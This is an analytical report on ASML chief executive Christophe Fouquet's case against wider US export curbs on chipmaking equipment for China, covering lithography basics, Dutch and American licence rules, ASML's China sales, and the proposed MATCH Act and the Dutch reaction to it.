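# ASML chief Christophe Fouquet's case against wider US chip export curbs on China

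## What can ASML sell to China, and who decides?

ASML, a Dutch company, makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and it sells none of these to China. It sells Chinese chipmakers many older machines, but in April 2026 members of the US Congress introduced a bill, the MATCH Act, that would cut off much of this trade. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, opposes wider curbs. He argues that economics drives the American pressure more than security does, that the current curbs hold China back, and that wider ones would speed up ASML's Chinese rivals.

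Fouquet is French and worked for two American chip-equipment makers, KLA-Tencor and Applied Materials, before he joined ASML in 2008 (Data Center Dynamics, *ASML CEO Peter Wennink retires, replaced by Christophe Fouquet*). He took charge of ASML's most advanced technology in 2018 and became chief business officer in 2022 (Middleton, 2024, *Introducing Christophe Fouquet, ASML's new CEO*). Peter Wennink, chief executive since 2013, stepped down at the shareholders' meeting on 24 April 2024, and Fouquet began a four-year term the next day (ASML, 2024). Most of the export rules in force today date from Wennink's time as chief executive.

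### What the machines can print

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML explains in ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The wavelength is that of the light source, and the numerical aperture measures how well the optics gather and focus that light. The factor k1 covers everything else engineers can tune in the optics and the process. It cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.3 is difficult but workable.

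ASML sells deep ultraviolet (DUV) and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or longer (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). The most capable are immersion machines, which have a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, which no lens working in air can reach. At k1 = 0.3, the formula gives 0.3 × 193 / 1.35, or about 43 nanometres. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Lenses absorb this light, so the machines focus it with mirrors, which limits their standard aperture to 0.33. The shorter wavelength more than makes up for the smaller aperture, and the formula gives 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 12 nanometres. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. In DUV it competes with Canon and Nikon of Japan.

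Chipmakers can get below 43 nanometres with immersion DUV by splitting one layer over several exposures, a method called multi-patterning. The machine prints every second line, the factory etches that pattern into the wafer, and the machine then prints the lines in between. In ideal conditions, two exposures reach the equivalent of about 21 nanometres and four reach about 11, which is slightly finer than a single EUV exposure. Chinese chipmakers have used this method to make advanced chips without EUV.

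This workaround is expensive because each extra exposure needs its own mask (the blueprint that the machine projects), more time on the machine and more processing steps. Each exposure is also another chance to ruin the chip. Suppose, for illustration, that every exposure leaves 98% of the good chips on a wafer intact, and that a chip has ten critical layers. If the factory prints each layer once, 0.98 to the tenth power, or 82%, of the chips work. If it prints each layer four times, 0.98 to the fortieth power, or 45%, work. The factory then makes four times as many exposures but gets little more than half as many good chips, so each good chip takes over seven times as many exposures. Real defect rates vary and fall with practice, so these numbers don't estimate any actual factory's yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work).

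Multi-patterning also depends on overlay, which is how accurately the machine can place one exposure on top of another. If the second set of lines lands a few nanometres off, the gaps are uneven and the circuit may fail. Two immersion machines with the same light and aperture can therefore differ a good deal in how useful they are for advanced chips, and the export rules are based on this difference.

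### Why an installed machine still needs its maker

A lithography machine does not run for long without servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes ASML engineers who work full time in customers' factories, doing preventive maintenance, recalibrating the machines and regularly replacing worn parts such as the laser that supplies the light. ASML's control software uses measurements from finished wafers to correct the next exposures, and ASML considers the software necessary for making the smallest features.

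About 95% of the machines that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of total sales. A government setting export policy therefore has to decide separately about sales of new machines and about service and upgrades for the machines that Chinese factories already own.

### The licence rules

EUV machines were the first to be restricted. European rules on goods with both civil and military uses require a licence to ship one out of the EU, and the Dutch government decides on ASML's applications. It has granted no licence for China since 2019, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine there.

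In October 2022 the US Commerce Department brought in much broader controls, which required American companies to get a licence to sell chipmaking tools to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. For processors, that meant roughly the generations labelled 16 and 14 nanometres and anything newer. The department also barred "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, from supporting such factories without a licence. ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands, so it could keep shipping DUV machines, but its American staff could not help the most advanced Chinese factories run them.

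The Netherlands followed with its own DUV controls. From 1 September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and all later immersion models. Because ASML's modern immersion machines share a wavelength and aperture, the Dutch regulation distinguished them by overlay, a measure of how accurately they align chip layers, and set the threshold at 1.5 nanometres.

In October 2023 Washington went further than The Hague, extending its controls to immersion machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres. That brought in two older models, the NXT:1970i and the NXT:1980i. Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog-fueled surge* (2026) lists a version of the latter, the NXT:1980Di, in its timeline. American export law normally covers a foreign-made machine bound for China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. For these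 models, the Commerce Department cut that threshold to zero when the buyer was a factory making advanced chips, so a single controlled American part was enough. It exempted machines that the exporting country controlled itself.

The Dutch government used that exception a year later, on 7 September 2024, when it put the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i on its own list. ASML has since applied to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to export them. In practice, this changed who decides more than it changed what ASML could sell.

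Later changes have been smaller. In December 2024 the US widened its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, to cover more chipmaking tools, but it exempted tools from the Netherlands and Japan. ChinaTalk counts this as the last substantive American update. In January 2025 the Dutch government added certain measuring and inspection systems to its list. In November 2025 the EU adopted some of the Dutch controls, including those on immersion machines, for all member states. This changed nothing for ASML, which already needed the licences. The US also introduced a rule extending its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, then suspended it until 10 November 2026 as part of a trade deal with China. ASML expected that rule to affect only a few of its business partners.

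Under these rules, ASML needs no Dutch licence to sell China dry DUV machines, which work without the water film, but it cannot sell EUV machines there. Immersion machines fall in between, and accounts of the rules for them differ slightly. Van Gerven (2026) writes in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* that ASML must apply for a licence to ship the more advanced models to certain Chinese companies. ASML says the requirement depends on the machine and applies to all exports outside the EU. These accounts can both be true if licences are easy to get for some Chinese buyers and hard to get for others, and van Gerven notes that the system lets ASML keep supplying part of the Chinese market.

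Dutch law determines which new machines can leave the Netherlands. American law applies directly to ASML's American employees, to American-made parts, and to sales of such parts to Chinese companies on the US blacklist. ASML says it controls neither the American licensing process nor the approval criteria.

Dutch and American rules differ most on servicing. The Dutch government still lets ASML maintain and repair machines in China. According to ChinaTalk, this includes work at factories known to make advanced chips and on models that ASML could no longer sell them. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to do the same for their own equipment. The ban on US persons has little effect on ASML's servicing because the company recruits most of its service engineers for China locally. Every ASML machine contains some American technology, so the US could go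 further by ending the Dutch exemption and applying the Foreign Direct Product Rule to both machines and servicing. The MATCH Act would require this if the Netherlands does not tighten its own rules.

### How much ASML sells to China

Press reports have put China's share of ASML's 2025 sales at both 29% and 33%, and both figures are correct. Customers in China accounted for 29.1% of total net sales in 2025, down from 36.1% in 2024, according to ASML's annual report. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* gives China 33% of 2025 net system sales, which exclude servicing and upgrades, down from 41%. ASML's *Form 6-K* (2026), its January filing with the US securities regulator, gives system sales of €24.5 billion and total sales of €32.7 billion.

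Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* describes the same 33% and 41% as shares of the number of machines sold. This looks like a misreading, because ASML's regional breakdown is in euros. *ASML Q3 2025 slides*, an Investing.com article, also describes the breakdown as net system sales by destination.

| Year | China, share of system sales | China, share of total sales | Total-sales share in euros |
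|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 29% (Caixin Global) | – |
| 2024 | 41% | 36.1% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | 29.1% | €9.5 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | – | about 20% | about €9 billion |

The euro amounts are the percentages multiplied by ASML's total sales or, for 2026, by its latest sales forecast. The 2023 percentage comes from Caixin Global, which reports it as a share of total revenue. ASML published the percentages of total sales for 2024 and 2025.

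ASML's sales to China came to €9.5 billion in 2025, of which systems made up about €8.1 billion, a third of ASML's total system sales. The difference suggests that service and upgrades in China brought in roughly €1.4 billion, provided that ASML counts Chinese customers the same way in both figures. That would be about 17% of ASML's service revenue, a much smaller share than China has of system sales.

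ASML's DUV business depends on China far more than the headline share suggests. ASML sells no EUV machines there, so the whole €8.1 billion must have come from the roughly €12.9 billion it earned worldwide from DUV machines and measuring equipment. China therefore accounted for more than 60% of ASML's 2025 sales excluding EUV machines and servicing. Fouquet has a large commercial interest to defend, although the EUV business, which the proposed curbs would not affect, is growing much faster.

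China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to Caixin Global. Heise's *Lithography systems* reports ASML's explanation that it had "underserved" Chinese customers before 2022 and then worked through a long backlog of their orders. Stockpiling ahead of tighter rules would produce much the same pattern, so sales figures alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

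ASML has expected the boom to end since at least October 2025, when it warned that Chinese sales would "decline significantly" in 2026 (ASML, 2025). In January 2026 it forecast that they would fall to about 20% of total sales, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. It still expected about 20% in October 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

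China's expected share of ASML's 2026 sales stayed at about 20% while the forecast for total sales rose. In January ASML expected sales of €34–39 billion, so 20% meant €6.8–7.8 billion from China. ASML (2026) raised the forecast to €43–45 billion in July, and by October it stood at €44–45 billion, according to CFi.CN's *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. A fifth of that is about €9 billion, only some 6% less than China spent in 2025. Most of the drop in China's share therefore comes from faster growth elsewhere, driven by demand for AI chips. The 20% figure is also approximate, and at 21.5% Chinese sales would not have fallen at all.

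ASML's revenue from mainland China rose 109.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to CFi.CN. Rochefort (2026) makes clear in *Les ventes d'ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* that this is growth over the previous quarter, not the previous year. ASML's total sales also reached a record €11.7 billion that quarter, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up with AI* (2026), and it sold 17 more immersion machines than in the quarter before.

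China's share of system sales varies widely from quarter to quarter because each machine costs tens of millions of euros, and a few deliveries on either side of a quarter's end can move the share by several points. In 2025 it rose from 27% in the second quarter to 42% in the third, yet the full-year share was still lower than in 2024. ASML kept its forecast of about 20% on the day it published the 2026 jump, so the most likely explanation is that deliveries bunched up after a weak second quarter.

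I would treat that forecast with caution, though, because ASML has underestimated its sales to China before. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* acknowledges that DUV sales there in 2025 "turned out to be stronger than anticipated". On the October 2026 earnings call, Fouquet called Chinese demand strong and said he expects new factories under construction to support it in 2027 and beyond.

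## What has Fouquet argued, and how has his argument changed?

In July 2024, less than three months after taking over, Fouquet told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the world needed the chips China was making. He meant mature chips, which are made on older production lines and used in products such as cars and consumer electronics. Western governments were complaining that China was building too much capacity to make them. According to Lim's *China is still a decade behind the U.S. in chip technology* (2024), Fouquet replied that Europe could not cover half of its own needs and that "there is no point in stopping someone from producing something you need". He said governments that worried about China should build their own factories, to which ASML would also sell machines.

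That argument was about supply, and it would hold even if Washington's security concerns were entirely sincere. Two months later, Fouquet began to question their sincerity.

### 2024: Washington's motives

The US government had been pressing since April 2024 for ASML to stop servicing some of the machines it had already sold to China. At a Citi conference in New York on 4 September, Fouquet said the American campaign to restrict ASML's exports had become more "economically motivated" over time, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. He said it was "getting harder and harder" to argue that national security was the reason. He expected more pressure for restrictions but also more pushback, and hoped for "a certain equilibrium" that would give businesses some clarity and stability.

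This claim is milder than the headline on TechCentral's copy, which dropped the word "more". Fouquet was describing a change in motives, so security could have been the original reason and may still be part of it. In Reuters' account, he gave no evidence for the change and did not say whose economic interests he meant.

He also argued in New York that the existing restrictions were holding China back. Toby Sterling of Reuters first reported that he expected them to limit Chinese advances. In the fuller report, he argued that the advances were already slowing. Both are paraphrases, so it is unclear whether he was making a forecast or an observation.

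At a Bloomberg technology summit in London on 22 October, Fouquet again predicted that the US would keep pressing its allies to restrict exports. He said the question was what was right for the Netherlands and Europe, according to Bloomberg's *ASML Chief Sees US Pushing for More China Chip Restrictions* (2024). Sterling (2024) reported in *ASML CEO says US pressure for export restrictions will continue* that Fouquet thought European governments were starting to ask whether curbs on older equipment were security policy or trade policy, and whether they worked. Fouquet welcomed what he called "a more rational discussion", van Gerven (2024) reported in *ASML CEO sets heart on more assertive EU*.

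In London he also gave a reason for doubting the security case. Much of China's focus was on mainstream semiconductors, he said in Bloomberg's *Tech war*, which was "very different from AI". If Chinese factories mostly use ASML's machines for ordinary chips, a ban would mostly affect the production of those chips. But the same immersion machines can also print advanced chips, so the security question also depends on whether governments can keep the machines away from the few factories that make them.

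In December 2024 Fouquet told the Dutch newspaper NRC that the ban on exporting EUV machines would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West, according to a machine translation in Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. "That really has an effect," he added. TrendForce's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet* (2024) also links the estimate to the EUV ban. In July Fouquet had put China a decade behind the US, so his estimate had hardly changed.

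### 2025: an appeal to Europe

Fouquet told The Economist in March 2025 that Europe must "decide for itself what it wants". He added that Europe's leading companies might leave if they did not get the support they needed. Van Gerven (2025) points out in *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US* that leaving was never realistic for a company with so many European suppliers. Fouquet told a Dutch television programme that ASML was extremely likely to stay.

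He sounded less sure of his influence in another interview that year, published the week the Dutch government collapsed. "A large part of it is still out of our hands," he said of the trade fights, according to an excerpt on OODA Loop.

By December 2025 he was talking about AI more directly. In a video interview excerpted in Reportify's *ASML CEO* (2025), he said the US was far ahead of China in AI and that everyone in China wanted to buy chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. The interview was titled "China Won't Accept Being Cut Off From AI Chips", which is close to the argument he made the following year, though the publisher may have chosen the wording. A few days later, Deep News' *ASML Holding NV Executive Interview* (2025), an item on an investor site, reported that an unnamed ASML executive said the company intended to keep China behind. The item has too little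 detail to attribute the statement to Fouquet, but he later proposed much the same thing.

### 2026: what a ban would make China do

On 20 May 2026, the month after the MATCH Act reached Congress, Fouquet told Reuters at a technology event in Antwerp that tighter restrictions would speed up China's efforts to build rival tools. If the reporter were put in a desert with no more access to food, he asked, how long would it take to make a garden? "It's a matter of survival," he said. He also called for more consistent export rules.

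Fouquet told Reuters that the DUV machines ASML sells to China use technology introduced in 2015, which he counted as eight chip generations ago. Eight generations in 11 years would mean a new one about every 16 months. Chipmakers usually take closer to two years, so 11 years is a safer measure of the gap than eight generations.

His estimates of the gap measure different things:

| Date | What is behind | Size of the gap | Source |
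|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | China's chip technology, compared with the US | About 10 years | Lim |
| December 2024 | China's chipmaking, compared with the West, because of the EUV ban | 10 to 15 years | Tom's Hardware |
| May 2026 | The DUV machines ASML sells to China | 11 years, or eight generations by his count | Sterling |

The two 2024 figures describe what Chinese factories can make, while the 2026 figure describes the age of the technology they can buy from ASML. Multi-patterning lets factories make more advanced chips with older machines, so chips made on machines that are 11 years behind are not necessarily 11 years behind themselves.

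In September 2026 Fouquet put the desert argument in more general terms to the Financial Times. Two Russian state outlets carried his remarks, and their accounts agree on the substance. He accepted that governments might restrict some technologies for legitimate reasons, according to *阿斯麦公司总裁：对技术出口施加过度限制将使中国更加强大* (2026), from 俄罗斯卫星通讯社, the Chinese service of the Sputnik news agency. But he said going too far would have the opposite effect to the one they wanted. In the account by Ананьева (2026), *Глава самой дорогой компании ЕС*, he said that excessive limits drive people to despair, which gives them a huge appetite for speeding up their own development, and that at some point they may become strong competitors.

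The argument had become ASML's official position by mid-October. Roger Dassen, the company's finance chief, told reporters after the third-quarter results that passing the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to Zhang.

Fouquet may also have extended his argument to servicing. 凤凰网's *ASML总裁急了* (2026), a user-posted item on a Chinese news portal, reports that he argued ending maintenance would not stop Chinese factories from making chips. He reportedly said ASML would lose control over the machines and other companies' teams would step in at once. The item does not say when or where he made these remarks, so they deserve less weight than his interviews. They are consistent with ASML's position in 2024, when Tom's Hardware reported that the company wanted to keep control of its machines in China so that sensitive information would not leak to local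 repair firms.

The two parts of the servicing argument are in tension. Servicing gives ASML much of a hold over Chinese factories only if other firms could not immediately replace its engineers. But in that case, ending it would hurt those factories, which is what supporters of a ban want. Fouquet could still be right if other firms could keep the machines running, though less well, and learned ASML's methods in the process.

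On 25 November 2026 Semafor reported Fouquet's most concrete proposal, to keep a "generation gap" with China by withholding the newest tools and selling older ones. This resembles current practice, but the phrase could describe two different policies. Today's rules name particular models and overlay thresholds. If those stay fixed, China falls further behind each time ASML brings out a better machine. A constant gap would instead let China buy newer machines as ASML's best machines improved. If governments set the gap at the 11 years implied by Fouquet's remark in Antwerp, China could buy 2019 technology in 2030, and ASML was already selling EUV machines in 2019. Anyone judging the proposal would need to know which version he means and whether EUV sales to China would stay banned permanently.

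### The later argument, step by step

Fouquet has made this case mostly through images and short remarks. Put together, they amount to roughly this:

1. Chinese chipmakers would rather buy proven foreign machines than rely on new domestic ones.
2. As long as they can buy machines that are good enough for most of their chips, Chinese toolmakers have fewer customers and less urgency.
3. A ban on those machines turns domestic tools into a matter of survival, so China puts far more effort into them.
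4. With that effort, China eventually builds tools that compete with ASML's.
5. Withholding only the newest machines keeps China years behind without provoking the same effort.

Therefore a wider ban would leave China less far behind in the long run than the present restrictions do.

Fouquet has explicitly stated the claims about survival and future competitors. In the desert story, nobody digs a garden while food is still arriving, which implies the claims about what buyers prefer.

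Fouquet's argument assumes that China could work harder on lithography than it does now. If Chinese firms and the state are already working as hard as they can, a wider ban would take machines away without adding urgency. China began trying to replace ASML's machines well before the MATCH Act. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei and its partners had started exploring EUV by the end of 2024, once they understood that they would not get ASML's EUV machines. This supports Fouquet's view that a ban prompts development. It also means that the EUV ban, which he credits with holding China back by 10 to 15 years, prompted China to develop its own technology.

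He can resolve this difficulty if the effect of a ban depends on how hard the banned machine is to copy. In July 2024 he thought China would struggle to recreate EUV machines. Banning a machine that hard to copy could delay China by many years, even if the ban provoked a great effort to build one. Older DUV machines are easier to copy, so banning them would delay China less. But China may well learn to build DUV machines whether or not ASML keeps selling them, and continued sales would then mainly delay the arrival of a Chinese competitor.

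A factory that loses access to immersion machines soon makes fewer advanced chips, while a rival toolmaker may take a decade to emerge. Someone who thinks the next few years will be decisive could therefore accept all of Fouquet's premises and still support the ban.

### How the argument depends on existing controls

When Fouquet says China is far behind, he is largely saying that export controls work. He told the New York audience that existing restrictions were limiting China, and he attributed its 10-to-15-year lag to the EUV ban. The lag is therefore poor evidence against controls in general. Fouquet uses it to argue that governments have already done enough.

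In both 2024 and 2026, Fouquet wanted governments to keep export restrictions roughly as they were, but his reasons changed. In 2024 he argued that further restrictions were unnecessary and that their motives were suspect, and in 2026 that they would backfire. He accepted in September 2026 that some limits were legitimate, and the "generation gap" would keep the newest machines out of China.

Fouquet's emphasis changed, and his later argument is the better one. A government can pursue a sound security policy for commercial reasons, so whether American officials have economic motives has little bearing on whether a restriction works. His claims about incentives address the policy's effect. They also give a senator who wants China to stay behind a reason to vote against the MATCH Act, which an attack on Washington's motives could not. The timing suggests that the bill prompted the change, though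 in his London remarks of October 2024 he had already raised the question of whether curbs work.

### Fouquet and Wennink

Van Gerven considers Fouquet more outspoken about the export bans than Peter Wennink was. Under Wennink, ASML spoke cautiously in public. In January 2023, as governments were finalising wider curbs, it promised to keep informing them about the potential impact of any proposed rule (Fortune, 2023).

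Wennink spoke more freely after he retired. In July 2024 he told Dutch radio that people were not conducting the debate on the basis of "facts or content or numbers or data" but of "ideology". Both men therefore doubted that evidence about security was driving American policy, but Fouquet blamed economic motives and Wennink blamed ideology. A government with economic motives may settle for a deal, as Fouquet's hope for an equilibrium assumes, but one driven by ideology has much less to bargain over.

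Fouquet and Wennink also defend the China business differently. Wennink lobbied Western governments against tight restrictions and complained to senior Chinese politicians about the protection of ASML's intellectual property. He said officials in Washington had come to see him as a "friend" of China, and answered that he was a friend to his customers, suppliers, employees and shareholders. Fouquet now tells Washington that selling to Chinese customers is a way to keep them behind.

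## What does Washington want, and why?

American officials and legislators have tried for more than two years to widen the restrictions on ASML's business in China, which Fouquet would leave roughly as they are. They want ASML to stop servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories, and since April 2026 many in Congress have also wanted to end sales of immersion DUV machines to China. The MATCH Act would do both, with or without Dutch consent.

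### Requests to allies in 2024

The Biden administration first targeted the servicing of chipmaking equipment already in China. In spring 2024 Alan Estevez, then the Commerce Department's head of export controls, said publicly that Washington was discussing with allies which equipment they should stop servicing there. Unlike a ban on new machines, withdrawing service engineers would reduce what existing factories can make.

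The Dutch government did not agree. Dick Schoof, then prime minister, said in August 2024 that it would weigh ASML's economic interests, which he called extremely important, against other risks. His government continued to allow ASML to service machines in China.

On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department announced a package that put 140 companies on its trade blacklist, many of them Chinese makers of chip tools. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the aim was to weaken China's ability to make the advanced chips it uses to modernise its military. The administration could have used the wider Foreign Direct Product Rule to control ASML's exports, but it chose to exempt Dutch tools. The MATCH Act would largely take that choice away from the president's officials.

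### The allegation about an EUV machine

In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML that one of its EUV machines might be in China. ASML denied it. Fouquet said the machines are the size of a bus and the company knows where each one is.

That is a good reason to doubt that a whole machine has gone missing. Only a handful of chipmakers own EUV machines, and a machine cut off from ASML's engineers, parts and software would be hard to keep running. An outside auditor could also check ASML's list against the machines in its customers' factories. Fouquet's answer doesn't cover parts or technical knowledge, which are much easier to move.

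Lutnick's allegation, even if true, has little direct bearing on the DUV dispute. Dutch law already prevents EUV sales to China, so a machine there would point to smuggling and poor enforcement. The allegation could still make Congress less willing to trust ASML or the Dutch government to police their own rules.

### How the MATCH Act would work

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the first version of the act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April with five Republican and five Democratic co-sponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on 13 April. Its sponsors were the Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader.

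Both versions combine a ban on certain equipment with a ban on certain customers. The equipment ban would apply to any factory in China, whether it makes chips for cars or AI processors. It would cover all immersion DUV machines, and the House bill adds "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The overlay thresholds that now separate one immersion model from another would no longer matter.

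The customer ban is wider, because it covers almost anything containing American technology, including dry DUV machines and spare parts. It applies to any Chinese-owned factory in China that makes advanced chips and to all the factories of five companies:

- SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker
- Hua Hong, another contract chipmaker, which makes mostly mature chips
- Huawei, which designs AI chips and works with Chinese factories to produce them
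- CXMT and YMTC, which make memory chips

It also applies to every Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment. The House bill names ten of them, including SMEE, China's main lithography company. Foreign companies that already run factories in China, such as Samsung and SK Hynix, could keep supplying them.

The two bills set out the same basic sequence:

1. Within 60 days of the act becoming law, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment and factories it covers.
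2. Meanwhile they press allied governments to adopt matching controls, and they brief Congress on progress by day 90.
3. By day 150 the US tightens its own rules where necessary, and the two departments tell Congress which allies have matched them. They can extend the deadline for allies once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
4. For any ally that has not matched them, the Commerce Department places that country's machines under American law. It bans the listed equipment from China, prohibits other sales to the listed factories and refuses licences for servicing there.
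5. If the ally later adopts equivalent controls, the US can lift its own. It must restore them if the ally weakens its rules.

The fourth step relies on the Foreign Direct Product Rule and similar powers. The bills would let Washington claim authority over a foreign machine if it was designed or made with American technology, contains any controlled American part, or contains chips presumably made with American tools. The last test alone would cover nearly any modern machine with electronics.

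The House bill also allows Washington to restrict how foreign companies use essential parts that already fall under American law. ASML gets its DUV light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego, so the Commerce Department could forbid Cymer to supply any that would end up in China. ASML would then struggle to ship an immersion machine to a Chinese customer even if the Dutch government had granted a licence.

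The definition of servicing is just as broad. It covers installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and maintenance advice, whether provided remotely or in person. ASML's practice of hiring service engineers locally would no longer protect the company.

### How the House softened the bill

Baumgartner offered a revised text when the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 22 April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gives allies more time and makes several restrictions less absolute.

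| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee text, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Immersion DUV | Listed outright | Listed outright | Covered through US control-list categories |
| Cryogenic etching tools | Listed | Listed | No longer listed |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named | Named | No longer named |
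| Licences for new equipment | Denied | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing | Denied | Denied | Required |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

Cryogenic etching tools cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, mainly in memory chips. The committee text also drops two other groups of tools from its list, but officials could add any of the dropped tools if they found that China could not make comparable versions. SMIC, CXMT and YMTC remain covered through a reference to an earlier defence law, if they were under American restrictions at the start of 2026. Huawei and Hua Hong would face the customer ban only at factories that make advanced chips.

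The changes do little to help ASML sell new immersion machines. The committee text takes its definition from the American control list but ignores one of the list's technical parameters, apparently the overlay test. If so, the text covers immersion machines of any accuracy, as the first version did. A presumption of denial still leaves officials some room to approve an exception.

The change on servicing could matter more. The committee text requires a licence but doesn't direct officials to refuse it, so the US could allow some maintenance to continue. A later clause on reporting to Congress calls for servicing applications to be reviewed "under the same standard", which might mean the presumption of denial that applies to equipment. The final wording will determine whether ASML loses most of its Chinese service business or has to apply for permission to keep it.

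Allies would get between five and ten months, depending on the version and any extension. If the act became law on 31 December 2026, the Netherlands would have until 30 May 2027 under the Senate's timetable and until 28 August under the committee's. In the meantime, Chinese factories would have a strong incentive to order as many machines and parts as they could. The drafters foresaw this and would require officials who want an extension to explain what they are doing to prevent stockpiling.

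### The sponsors' reasons

The sponsors' first reason is security. All three texts state that AI and other advanced computing are "transforming military affairs and the balance of power", and that the US and its allies have an advantage in the equipment behind them. Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026) gives the aim as closing "critical gaps" in existing controls. Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) describes the targets as "chokepoint" tools, meaning tools China cannot build itself.

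In a statement published by Senate Democrats, Ricketts justified covering the whole country by calling the current rules "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions that Beijing easily bypasses using front companies". Checking each buyer is not enough if a company can buy a machine for a permitted factory and then use it to help a forbidden one. Fouquet argues that much of China's chip industry makes ordinary chips. The sponsors would accept a loss of that production because they don't trust anyone to keep the machines out of advanced factories.

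Their second reason is fairness to American toolmakers, which already face tighter limits in China than ASML does. Ricketts said this "puts American companies last" and promised them a level playing field. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes the bill as an attempt to close gaps that favour foreign suppliers. It identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the main targets.

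The commercial reason also appears in the committee text, which forbids officials from granting an extension that would harm American companies' technology leadership relative to their allied competitors. The text also states that nothing in the act directs officials to impose controls on American companies that allied companies don't face in practice.

But fairness can't explain the whole bill. Washington could also make competition fairer by letting American engineers return to Chinese factories, which would please both the American toolmakers and ASML. The sponsors instead want to tighten the rules for everyone, and only the security argument supports that choice. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* notes that the bill would also write export controls into statute. That would make it harder for a future administration to give them up in a trade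 deal with Beijing, as this one did when it suspended its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

The bill also partly addresses Fouquet's prediction that a ban would create Chinese competitors. It would deny Chinese toolmakers such as SMEE the American and allied components they use to build their own machines. The sponsors are betting that losing these components would slow China down more than the urgency created by losing ASML's machines would speed it up.

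The Senate bill includes a test for when China has caught up. Chinese manufacturers would need to make enough of a tool to meet 75% of demand from the countries the act targets. Advanced chipmakers elsewhere would also have to be at least as willing to buy that tool as the market leader's, considering cost, speed and reliability. That is a high bar, because a Chinese factory with no alternative might gladly use a much worse machine. Immersion machines are on the bill's minimum list, so passing the test would not by itself free ASML to sell them.

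### What it could cost ASML

Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch business newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. That is most of what ASML expects to sell in China in 2026, so the estimate looks like an upper limit that assumes ASML finds no other buyers for the machines.

JP Morgan expects less damage. In early December 2026, the bank cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because it expected Chinese demand for the less advanced tools to dry up if the act took effect (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). Ten percent of ASML's expected 2026 sales would be about €4.5 billion. If China would otherwise still account for a fifth of sales in 2028, the forecast implies that ASML would lose about half of its business there. China's share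 may well be smaller by then, in which case ASML would lose more than half.

Neither figure shows what the act would do to profits. ASML could still sell dry DUV machines to Chinese factories not covered by the customer ban, and customers elsewhere might buy some of the immersion machines. Service revenue would be harder to replace because it depends on machines already in Chinese factories.

### How the Netherlands and China have responded

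Fouquet and Dassen object that the act would backfire. The Dutch government has mainly objected that the decision belongs to the Netherlands.

The Dutch government first tried to reassure Washington by joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI, in June 2026. According to Darroch, the government hoped this would persuade Congress that it was a reliable partner and that further limits on ASML were unnecessary. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten was still confident of a compromise in September.

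By November the Dutch government had hardened its tone, telling Politico that the act's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) described this as a formal rejection on the grounds of sovereignty and economic risk.

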